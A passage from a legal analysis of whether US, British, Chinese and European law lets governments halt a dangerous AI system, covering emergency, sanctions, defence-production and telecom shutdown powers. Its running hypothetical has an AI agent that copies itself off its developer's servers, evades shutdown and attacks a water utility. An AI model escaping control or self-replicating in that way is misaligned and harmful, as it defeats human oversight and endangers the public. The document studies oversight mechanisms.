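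Ministers cannot easily use the Act to make data centres prepare for a shutdown. Sobel's amendment would require data centres to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it, according to Computer Weekly. Emergency regulations could require the same things, but only once an emergency had arisen or was about to, and the regulations would lapse within 30 days. A minister might therefore have the legal power to stop an AI system when nobody at the data centre knew which machines to switch off.

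## Could US emergency economic and defence production powers stop an AI system?

Before British ministers can use their very broad emergency powers, they must fit the facts to a detailed definition of an emergency. In the US, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 doesn't define an emergency, so a President could declare one over an AI system at any time. The declaration wouldn't halt the system by itself, but it would let the President use powers in more than a hundred other statutes, each with its own conditions.

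The Act mostly regulates procedure. The President must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the statutes to be used. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Presidents renew readily. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lasted more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution. In 2019 Donald Trump vetoed two resolutions passed by Congress to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall.

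Courts have generally left it to the President to decide what counts as an "emergency", so a company fighting a halt order would gain little by arguing that an escaped AI agent is not one. It would do better to challenge the particular statute behind the order.

### A threat from abroad

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency, the President can use it to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part" outside the United States.

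Presidents have found dozens of threats "unusual and extraordinary", some of them decades old. The phrase sets no minimum probability of harm and does not require the harm to be imminent, so a President who feared that a foreign model would help criminals break into banks could act before anyone had tried it. The statute also sets no standard of proof, though the President must report to Congress on why the threat qualifies.

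The requirement that the threat have a foreign source is a much more serious limit. Foreign spies who steal a model's weights would meet it, and so would hackers abroad who use an American model. Barack Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad in 2015, and later Presidents renewed it, so sanctions on foreigners who attack with AI agents may not need a new declaration. An American company's agent that escapes from an American laboratory, with no foreigner involved, wouldn't meet the requirement.

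IEEPA lets the President block or prohibit almost any use or transfer of property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has some interest in it, and only if the property or the person dealing with it is under US jurisdiction. If a US developer runs a model on its own servers for customers at home and abroad, a foreign customer's subscription supplies a foreign interest. That interest would support an order cutting that customer off, but it is a poor basis for switching the model off for Americans. Government lawyers might instead cite the developer's foreign shareholders, but that argument would extend the statute to almost every large American company.

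Even where there is a foreign interest, the President may not use IEEPA to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A chatbot's essays and pictures look like informational materials too, and Legion LegalTech made a similar argument in its abandoned lawsuit over Fable 5. The argument is weaker for agents, because actions such as logging in to a water company's controls and closing a valve don't send anyone a publication.

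### Chinese models with published weights

In 2019 Trump used IEEPA to give the Commerce Department control over foreign-linked information technology. Under the resulting rules, Commerce can prohibit a transaction in technology that was designed, developed, made or supplied by someone under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The transaction must also pose one of these risks:

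- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- an unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans.

None of these tests specifies how likely the harm must be, and only the infrastructure test specifies how severe. "Undue" suggests that officials should weigh the risk against the technology's benefits and any available safeguards. Officials need little proof of past harm. When Commerce banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, it relied on the Russian government's power over the company and the software's deep access to customers' machines, and did not have to prove that Moscow had misused either.

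The rules would apply to an AI service that a Chinese company runs for American customers, because the developer is under Chinese jurisdiction and customers' data may pass through its servers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder case. The rules cover the installation and use of technology that a Chinese company only developed, so their wording probably covers a Chinese model running on an American firm's own computers. But Commerce's authority comes from IEEPA, which requires a continuing foreign interest in the property. A developer that has released its weights under a permissive licence may keep little more than a copyright, if weights can have one. A file that anyone can download for free also resembles a publication, although the government would answer that weights are working software.

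Commerce would also need different evidence. Kaspersky could send updates to its customers' machines, whereas a Chinese developer cannot reach a copy of its model running offline in the United States. Commerce would need tests showing that the weights themselves were dangerous, for example because the model inserted flaws into the code it wrote. It would also normally have to give the parties 30 days to respond to a proposed ban. A ban could keep the model out of American companies and cloud services, but it would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

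### Orders to produce

The government can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without a declared emergency or a foreign source for the threat. Under Title I, the President can order a company to put certain contracts ahead of its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Section 705 allows the government to demand information. The test throughout is loose. For priority orders and allocations, the President need only think the step "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense. Bullock and colleagues show how far Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" since the Korean War. It now includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which would easily cover an agent that threatened the power grid.

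Congress's 2019 renewal of the defence production powers ran only until September 2025. A developer's lawyers would first check whether a later extension covered an order made in December 2026, because the order would be invalid without one.

A priority order is poorly suited to halting an AI system because it requires a company to supply something. In theory, the government could fill a data centre with urgent work until no capacity remained for the dangerous model, but the developer could then rent machines elsewhere.

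The allocation power is more promising, because Commerce's regulations allow it to direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to prohibit the use of selected facilities. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country, so the Act can clearly support a restriction. But that restriction saved a scarce product for people who needed it, which an order to stop a model because it is dangerous would not do unless officials claimed to need its computers for something else. The Act also bars the President from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace without finding it scarce, critical and essential to national defense.

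Bullock and colleagues still thought in 2024 that officials were reasonably likely to use Title I for some part of AI licensing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used Section 705 of the Defense Production Act for a narrower purpose, requiring developers to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and their safety tests. Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that objection legally dubious, and it is dubious when applied to a demand for reports. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statute could support a similar demand if it remained in force. Test results and logs may be the most useful thing the Act can provide to a government deciding whether to halt a system.

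In 2026 the government threatened to use the Act to make an AI company supply its model, rather than to stop an AI system. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth told the company at a meeting on 24 February to agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February or be labelled a supply chain risk. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

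Hegseth chose the label instead of the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on the Act. Anthropic would have had a decent defence, because Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude, and that a buyer demanding one was refusing its usual terms.

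### What judges check

The leading case on emergency action by a President is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him. The majority held that no statute authorized the seizure and that the Constitution did not give the President the power to act without one, though it did not deny that a strike would be dangerous. Two statutes, including the original Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. The majority also noted that Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947. If Congress voted down a power to halt AI systems and a President ordered a halt anyway, the developer would surely cite that passage.

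*Youngstown* is less useful against a President who is only managing the government's own purchases. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic argued that he lacked the authority. Judge Rita Lin rejected that claim in the California case, although she decided nearly everything else in Anthropic's favour. She held that the company's passing references to procurement statutes and Congress's power over spending did not show that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority.

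In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court similarly limited the use of IEEPA. Trump had imposed tariffs under the statute's power to "regulate" importation, but the Court held on 20 February that this wording does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The case concerned what the President may do in an emergency, so the finding of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" remains about as hard to challenge as before.

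IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting transactions, which mostly helps a government that wants to stop a foreign AI system. According to the dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, neither the majority nor the plaintiffs disputed that a President could ban all imports from a country. Officials would have more difficulty with a measure short of a ban, such as a fee for each query or a duty to retrain the model, because they would have to find words in the statute that cover it.

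In 2025 a lower court, the Court of International Trade, had gone further and held that some of the tariffs did not "deal with" the drug smuggling that Trump had declared an emergency, because they only put pressure on other governments to act against it. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so that reading remains unsettled. If it is right, a halt order under IEEPA would have to act on the dangerous system itself and could not be mainly a way to put pressure on its developer.

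### Two rulings on one "supply chain risk"

Hegseth's designation of Anthropic in March 2026 rested on two statutes about government purchasing, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Both statutes let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its own systems and contracts, but neither lets it halt a model. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for this. The two courts' rulings are nonetheless the best evidence so far of how judges treat an official's finding that an AI company is dangerous.

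Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute at issue, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, not at open disagreement over a contract, and found that the Pentagon, even when given "maximum deference", had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

The Pentagon's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, and two days before emailing the company that they were "very close" to a deal. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and this was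 not contradicted. That helped Anthropic in court, but it is a problem for anyone designing a halt power, because an order to the developer would not stop an installed copy.

Section 3252 also restricts court review when the Secretary limits disclosure of a decision. Lawfare, a legal publication, had argued that this might shield only the choice to withhold information from review, not the finding of risk. But the government filed its entire record publicly, and Lin reviewed all of it.

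The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean only skilful control, so the company's motive did not matter. The majority also thought that national security assessments called for "more deference". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, finding that the law targeted deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, fears that the majority's reading turns ordinary licence terms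 into a security risk.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On free speech, Lin saw the designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The appeals court instead attributed it to the company's refusal of contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

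The wording of the two statutes explains some of the difference between the rulings, but probably not all of it, because the appeals court was also more willing to accept the Pentagon's prediction. The same court would hear challenges under the AI Kill Switch Act. If that bill became law without a stricter standard of review, a developer could expect the court to defer similarly to a finding that its model had caused a covered incident.

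On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

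Whether a halt order stays in force during litigation may matter more to a company than the final judgment. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with military supply during a conflict. Anthropic then waited more than five months for a ruling. In California, by contrast, a preliminary injunction protected it for about as long.

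Lin also held that Anthropic should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before the designation took effect. The government can skip those steps if there is real urgency, as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it, the example Lin gave. A dispute over contract terms after months of cordial emails did not present that kind of urgency. An AI agent that can copy itself to another server presents much the same problem as the terrorist group.

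### The copied agent under these powers

At stage A of the copied-agent example, the information power in section 705 would be the most useful, if it was in force. Commerce could demand the developer's logs and test results to find out whether critical infrastructure was at risk, without first deciding what had caused the transfers. IEEPA would become available if the evidence pointed to foreign thieves.

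By stage B, investigators know that the agent copied itself, and the threat began with an American company. The government's best argument under IEEPA would be that the copy now runs in Britain, so the threat has a foreign source. That confuses where the danger is with where it came from, although a deferential court might accept it. The President still could not give the British hosting company orders. Sanctions could freeze the hosting company's American assets and forbid American firms to do business with it, but that would be a slow and hostile way to get one server shut down in a friendly country. An order to stop serving the European hospitals would bind the developer, but it would not "deal with" the copy.

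If the agent had copied itself to an American company's server in Virginia instead, IEEPA would probably be useless. Commerce might try an allocation order to take the server from whoever was renting it, but Commerce would need a national defense use for it. A judge could well dismiss that use as a pretext, as Lin did with the Pentagon's reasons for the designation.

The Defense Production Act first applies at stage C, because its definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. The President could order an American security firm to put the British water utility ahead of its other customers. The firm could help restore the water supply, but the President would still have no power to make the hosting company shut down the copy.

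## Could a government stop an AI system by closing networks?

An AI agent on a rented server needs a network connection to do most kinds of harm, so a government that cannot make anyone shut the agent down might cut the connection instead. Telecommunications law gives governments strong powers to do this, often on less evidence than an emergency statute requires. But legislators wrote most of these laws for businesses that carry signals, and a data centre running an AI model mainly computes.

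### The American war power over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) gives the President separate powers over radio and wire communication. To close a radio station, the President must proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, another national emergency, or a need to keep the country neutral. The President can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States.

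The difference matters because data centres connect to the internet mostly by fibre-optic cable. A runaway agent could easily count as a national emergency, but would be hard to call a threat of war unless a foreign state were behind it, for instance by sending agents to attack American power stations.

Section 706 sets no real standard of proof. The President need only "deem" the closure necessary for national security or defence, and judges have been reluctant to second-guess such decisions. In 1919 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the President had abused a wartime power over telephone lines as "beyond the reach of judicial power". *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, from CERL, a law and ethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, counts this among several highly deferential rulings. The case arose under an earlier law, but a company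 challenging a closure today would have to overcome that precedent.

The wire power ends six months after the war or threat does. Congress can end it sooner by a resolution that the President cannot veto, although a 1983 Supreme Court ruling makes it doubtful that such a resolution would be valid. A company that disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, which would do little to deter an AI developer, but its managers could go to prison for a year. The section provides compensation to owners if the government uses or controls their facilities, but not if the government only closes them.

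### How Roosevelt used it

Franklin Roosevelt used section 706 on 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, when he gave his powers under it to a Defense Communications Board in an order printed in the Federal Register (1941). JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) is therefore wrong that no President has ever used the section, and Bullock and colleagues are wrong to say the same of its radio power.

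At that point the section did not allow the President to close wire facilities. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended adding that power a week later. The committee argued that a President who controlled only radio could not control communications, because messages often travelled by both radio and wire. The country also had several thousand independent telephone companies, too many to negotiate with in an emergency. The committee stressed that no agency planned a general takeover like that of 1918, when Woodrow Wilson put the Postmaster General in charge of the telephone and telegraph systems.

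Congress passed the amendment in January 1942. *Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt, 1942) delegated the new power to the Board and added a stricter condition. The Board could close a facility only if closure was "essential" to national defence and the successful conduct of the war, and it had to disrupt industry and civilian morale as little as possible. Harry Truman revoked the wartime orders in 1947.

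Roosevelt had at first wanted to go further. According to Reason's *In a State of Emergency, the President Can Control Your Phone*, he told his press secretary on 11 December 1941 that the government should take over a national broadcast network. The statute would have allowed this, but the administration dropped the idea after James Fly, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), persuaded it that popular radio stars would make better propaganda than officials.

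### Does section 706 reach the internet?

The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of signals by "wire, cable, or other like connection", including facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Fibre-optic cable easily fits that definition. The 1941 committee also had in mind thousands of miles of wire owned by companies in other businesses, so the wire power probably isn't limited to telephone companies. According to Lawfare, the Obama administration testified that section 706 already gave it enough emergency authority over internet providers.

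Opderbeck, in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power*, is more doubtful. Opderbeck thinks the radio provision's phrase about devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" plainly refers to broadcasting equipment that the government already regulated, although taken literally it would cover anything that runs on electricity. In a later article, *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, Opderbeck warned that the FCC's claims of authority over internet providers, made to stop them favouring some traffic, might also strengthen a President's emergency powers over them. A federal appeals court weakened that link in January 2025 by holding that broadband is an "information service", which the FCC can regulate only lightly. But the power to close a wire facility does not expressly depend on FCC regulation, so the ruling may make little difference.

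Bullock and colleagues consider whether the radio power could close a data centre directly. The President can close a device that emits radiation at certain frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". They think this could arguably cover many networked computers, though perhaps not servers that communicate only through optical fibre. Even this limited argument seems strained, because Congress added the quoted words in 1951 to deny an enemy navigational help, and servers are not used for navigation.

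The power over wire communications is a better fit, but it probably covers only the cables and routers that serve a data centre, not the machines that run the model, because those machines are not "incidental" to sending signals. A President could use it to disconnect the data centre, but the servers inside could keep running.

Section 706 also offers few measures short of closure. In 2010 a Senate committee, quoted by Opderbeck, accepted that the President could shut down a network but doubted that he could order a company to block one piece of malicious traffic, or order an electricity company to protect its own systems. The government could perhaps take control of a network and do the blocking itself, but that is a drastic way to isolate one agent. West (2021), in *Building Cyber Walls*, considers existing powers "wholly inadequate" for quarantining computers during a massive cyberattack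 and calls for new legislation.

### The "internet kill switch" bills

A 2009 Senate bill, which critics called an internet kill switch, would have let the President declare a "cybersecurity emergency" and shut down internet traffic to compromised critical systems. The bill did not define such an emergency, set a time limit, or provide for court review.

Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced a more careful bill in June 2010. It allowed emergency measures only if "any individual or entity" was exploiting a cyber risk, or was about to, in a way that disrupted critical infrastructure or seriously threatened to. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would lapse after 30 days unless the President renewed them. This condition would have fit a hacker who used an AI agent, but lawyers could have argued over whether an agent acting without instructions was an "entity".

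The 2010 bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The same senators introduced another bill in February 2011, just after Egypt's government had cut off the internet during the uprising there. They limited an emergency to 120 days unless Congress extended it, and wrote that no official had authority to shut down the internet, under section 706 or otherwise. They also included a finding that a shutdown was technically impossible. Opderbeck remarks that the bill thus denied the President legal authority to do something it described as impossible. The Belfer Center's *The Saga of the 'Internet Kill Switch'* gives the finding some support, citing an assessment that the United States, with more than 40 internet providers, would be extremely resistant to disconnection.

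By 2012 the sponsors had dropped the emergency power. Lieberman said they had considered limiting the President's powers under the 1934 Act, but that the idea was so widely misunderstood that it endangered the rest of the bill. The campaign against a kill switch therefore left the older, vaguer power untouched. Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters proposed repealing the 1934 Act's shutdown provisions in the *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020*, which died in committee, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan.

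### A shutdown protocol with a secret test

The US government also has a procedure for cutting off mobile phone service. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials in New York shut down mobile service in several tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. In 2006 the federal government and phone companies agreed on Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) to coordinate any future shutdown, whether in one tunnel or across a metropolitan area. State or federal homeland security officials decide that a shutdown is needed. A federal coordination centre then asks questions to confirm the need before it alerts the companies.

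Those questions are the closest thing SOP 303 has to a trigger, and the government has kept them secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the document under freedom of information law. A federal judge ordered its release in 2013, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in 2015. It held that the government could withhold material if its release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or safety, without identifying who was at risk. In January 2016, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The litigation concerned only secrecy, so no court decided what evidence justifies a shutdown or which statute authorizes one.

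California has a much clearer rule. In 2011 San Francisco's regional rail operator cut mobile service in its stations to hinder a protest, and in 2013 the state legislature responded by restricting such shutdowns. Officials now normally need a judge to find probable cause that someone is using or will use the service unlawfully, and that serious and immediate danger will follow unless officials interrupt the service. If someone is in immediate danger of death, officials can act first and go to the judge afterwards. A similar procedure would suit an escaped AI agent, but the California law covers services that connect to the telephone network and carry emergency calls, and an AI model does neither. Shutting down phone masts would also do little to disconnect a server that uses fibre.

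### Britain's telecommunications powers

Section 132 of Britain's Communications Act 2003 sets one of the lowest thresholds of any British power that might be used on an AI system. A Secretary of State can act with "reasonable grounds for believing" that doing so is necessary to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, or in the interests of national security. The minister directs Ofcom, the communications regulator, which must then suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network, a communications service or "associated facilities".

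The threat need not amount to an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act, and Parliament does not have to approve the order. A suspension lasts indefinitely unless Ofcom sets an end date. The company can object only afterwards. It can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which since 2017 has applied judicial review principles instead of deciding the merits afresh.

A model served over the internet is probably not a communications service. The 2003 Act excludes "content services", which supply material for a network to carry, and a chatbot's answers look like such material. A data centre is harder to classify. "Associated facilities" include those that make possible, or support, other services provided over a network, as a data centre does. But on this reading nearly every web server in Britain would come under telecoms law, so a court might well confine the term to things like masts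 and cable ducts. The minister could avoid this question by having Ofcom restrict the internet provider that connects the data centre.

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 gave ministers a vaguer power until the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced it. They could give network operators directions that appeared necessary for national security or foreign relations, and could keep those directions secret. Ministers used section 94 to obtain phone and internet records in bulk, and did not admit this until November 2015.

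The 2016 Act instead provides for "national security notices", which require an operator to take specified steps. These may include steps to deal with an emergency. The minister must believe the steps are necessary for national security and proportionate, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve the decision before the notice takes effect. The Act's definition of a telecommunications service extends to helping people create, manage or store communications, so it probably covers a cloud host and perhaps a chatbot company too. A notice therefore suits a data centre better than the other British powers discussed here. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission, so customers might never learn why a system had stopped.

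The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 introduced vendor directions, which have a narrower purpose. They let a minister restrict how public telecoms companies use a named supplier's goods or services, again if the minister considers this necessary for national security and proportionate. In October 2022 the government used this power to order the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. It could also use the power to make telecoms companies stop using a particular AI model to manage their networks, but not to stop a hospital or a bank from using the model or to make a data centre switch it off. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centres directly.

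### China's regional restrictions

Article 58 of China's Cybersecurity Law (as numbered in the original 2016 text) allows temporary restrictions on network communications in particular regions if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on or approves them. The restrictions must serve national security and public order and respond to a major sudden "social security incident", a category in Chinese emergency law that includes riots and terrorist attacks. The article sets no standard of proof and provides no appeal.

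An AI agent that incited unrest would fit this trigger better than one that broke a water system by mistake, because Chinese law would more naturally class the second case as an accident. The law defines a "network" broadly enough to include computers that store and process information, so a data centre qualifies. But Article 58 covers restricting communications within a region and doesn't mention stopping a model that runs there.

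China's emergency planners have since considered AI specifically. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

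The guidelines would help officials decide how serious an incident was, but they are guidance for companies and create no new power to halt a system. Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks remain underdeveloped, because existing rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model's capabilities become dangerous. Those commitments would give China a basis for acting before an emergency, which Article 58 does not provide.

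### Cutting off the copied agent

At stage A of the copied-agent example, disconnection would help most if the unexplained transfers were still under way, because it could keep the weights from leaving. The developer can disconnect the system itself in minutes. Section 706 would be unavailable without a threat of war, and cutting off the developer's data centre would also end service to the European hospitals.

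At stage B, if test results showed that the model could attack important systems, a British minister would have good grounds to issue a national security notice requiring the hosting company to isolate the server. The minister might also be able to use section 132 to cut the connection through the internet provider. But a large data centre usually has several providers, and closing every line would cut off its other customers. That would be hard to call "necessary" while the host could unplug one machine. A block that wide could also breach human rights law.

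Isolation would stop the copy from sending itself elsewhere or receiving instructions over the internet. The copy would keep running, and it could still attack other machines in the data centre unless the host also disconnected it from the internal network. But investigators could examine the running system, including memory that they would lose if someone cut the power.

By stage C, disconnecting the server may be too late, because the agent could have left a program inside the water utility's computers. Disconnecting the utility might then be more useful, although engineers who manage its pumps remotely would also lose access. A regional shutdown of the kind Article 58 allows would slow any remaining copies, but it would also hamper the people searching for them, and a dormant copy could resume work when the network came back.

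## When does European human rights law accept that there is an emergency?

Shutting down an AI system interferes with the rights of the company that runs it, and often of its customers. The European Convention on Human Rights protects those rights in Britain and 45 other countries. The Convention is separate from EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a government has breached it.

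A government can defend a halt order under the European Convention on Human Rights by arguing that the order restricts rights no more than the Convention allows at any time. Alternatively, it can derogate, which means formally and temporarily departing from some of its obligations during an emergency. Derogation requires a graver threat than Britain's Civil Contingencies Act does, but most halt orders would not need it.

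### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Convention allows derogation in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may do only what is "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", and must respect its other obligations under international law. No emergency permits torture, slavery or retrospective punishment, so a government could never retrospectively criminalise running a particular model. The right to life still applies, except to deaths from lawful acts of war.

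The state must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, what it has done and why. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the state can do this after taking the measure. A delay of twelve days was acceptable in one case, but three months was too long in another. A government could therefore stop an AI system first and notify the Secretary General afterwards, but Article 15 does not apply without an official public notice of derogation.

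The court first defined a public emergency in *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* (1961), a case brought by a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army whom Ireland had detained without trial for five months. It described an exceptional crisis that "affects the whole population" and threatens "the organised life of the community". It found that the Irish government had "reasonably deduced" such an emergency from several facts, including the presence of a secret army on its territory. That wording suggests a standard of proof close to reasonable grounds to believe. Ireland had to draw a sensible conclusion from real facts, but did not have to prove that the state would otherwise have collapsed.

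The *Greek Case* of 1969 made the definition more precise. Army colonels had seized power in Greece in 1967 and derogated from the Convention. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the court did, found that no emergency justified this. It required four features:

- the emergency must be actual or imminent;
- its effects must involve the whole nation;
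- it must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life;
- it must be exceptional, in that the restrictions the Convention normally allows for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The fourth feature is the hardest to show for an AI system, because the Convention normally allows a government to switch off a dangerous machine.

The court later relaxed the second feature in *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978), accepting that terrorism in Northern Ireland was an emergency even though it mainly affected one region. It upheld detention without trial there, but ruled that British interrogation methods were inhuman and degrading treatment, which no derogation can excuse.

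In *Aksoy v Turkey* (1996), Kurdish separatist violence in the south-east also counted as an emergency. But Turkey had held Zeki Aksoy for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge, and the court ruled that the emergency did not require this. Three years earlier it had accepted detention for up to seven days in Northern Ireland, where detainees had better safeguards. Governments have generally found it easier to show that there was an emergency than to justify their response.

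### The Belmarsh case

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they might face torture abroad. It held sixteen people under a new law, several of them in Belmarsh prison. A minister needed only reasonable grounds to suspect someone of terrorism and to believe they were a risk. The tribunal that heard appeals described this standard as "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities", and said that hearsay from an unidentified informant could help to meet it.

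When the House of Lords ruled on the derogation on 16 December 2004, the Law Lords accepted by eight to one that there was an emergency. *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the later Strasbourg judgment, summarises their opinions. Lord Hope acknowledged that the government knew of no specific attack, but thought the threat of one was itself an emergency because terrorists would probably strike without warning.

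Lord Hoffmann dissented, writing that the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these". He accepted that there was credible evidence of a threat of serious attacks, but not that the attacks would threaten "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community".

Suppose an AI agent could cut off the water to several large cities, and many people might die while Parliament, the courts and the police kept working. That would probably be an emergency on the majority's view but not on Lord Hoffmann's.

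Britain lost anyway, because the majority found the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory. The law did not cover British suspects, some of whom posed the same kind of threat, and it let foreign suspects go free if they left for another country, even one as close as France. A halt power could have similar faults if ministers stopped only foreign models when British ones were equally dangerous, or if they merely made a hosting company remove an agent, which then moved to a server in France.

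In 2009 the Strasbourg court agreed with the House of Lords on both points. It held that a state need not wait for disaster before it acts, and that judges should assess the threat mainly on the facts known at the time. Judges may also consider later events, and the court noted the London bombings of July 2005. It rejected Lord Hoffmann's narrower test because it had previously accepted emergencies that endangered a state's institutions less than his test required.

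### Is the first test nearly empty?

The Strasbourg court gives national authorities latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, because they are closer to events. This margin is wide when a government decides whether there is an emergency. Critics complain that this leaves the first test with almost no content, and the 2009 judgment gives them some support. The court called it "striking" that Britain was the only state to have derogated over al-Qaeda when others also faced threats, but it accepted Britain's assessment. The court has also never expressly required an emergency to be temporary.

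The European Court of Human Rights guide describes only two cases that failed the first test, the *Greek Case* and *Dareskizb v Armenia* (2021). A newspaper publisher brought the second case after officials had stopped it from printing. Armenia could not show that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation, even though the protests were large and might have involved violence.

The court is probably less deferential than this record suggests, because nobody disputed that there was an emergency in Northern Ireland or south-east Turkey. A government could still expect to pass the first test if it had credible evidence that an AI system was about to disable the national power grid. It would be much less likely to pass if it had only a general forecast that AI was becoming dangerous.

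The margin of appreciation governs how an international court treats a government. It does not apply when British judges review ministers' decisions, though the judges may defer to ministers for other reasons. Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention* reports that the majority in the Belmarsh case regarded the existence of an emergency as essentially a political judgement, but gave the government much less latitude over whether its measures were proportionate.

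### Turkey, France and Covid-19

Turkey derogated after the attempted military coup of July 2016. The court accepted that the coup attempt had created an emergency, but ruled against Turkey in a series of cases. Some concerned people detained under an ordinary law that required facts giving rise to strong suspicion. Turkey had not changed that law during the emergency, so the derogation could not excuse detaining people without such facts. By the same reasoning, declaring an emergency over an AI system does not by itself lower the standard of proof in a government's existing laws.

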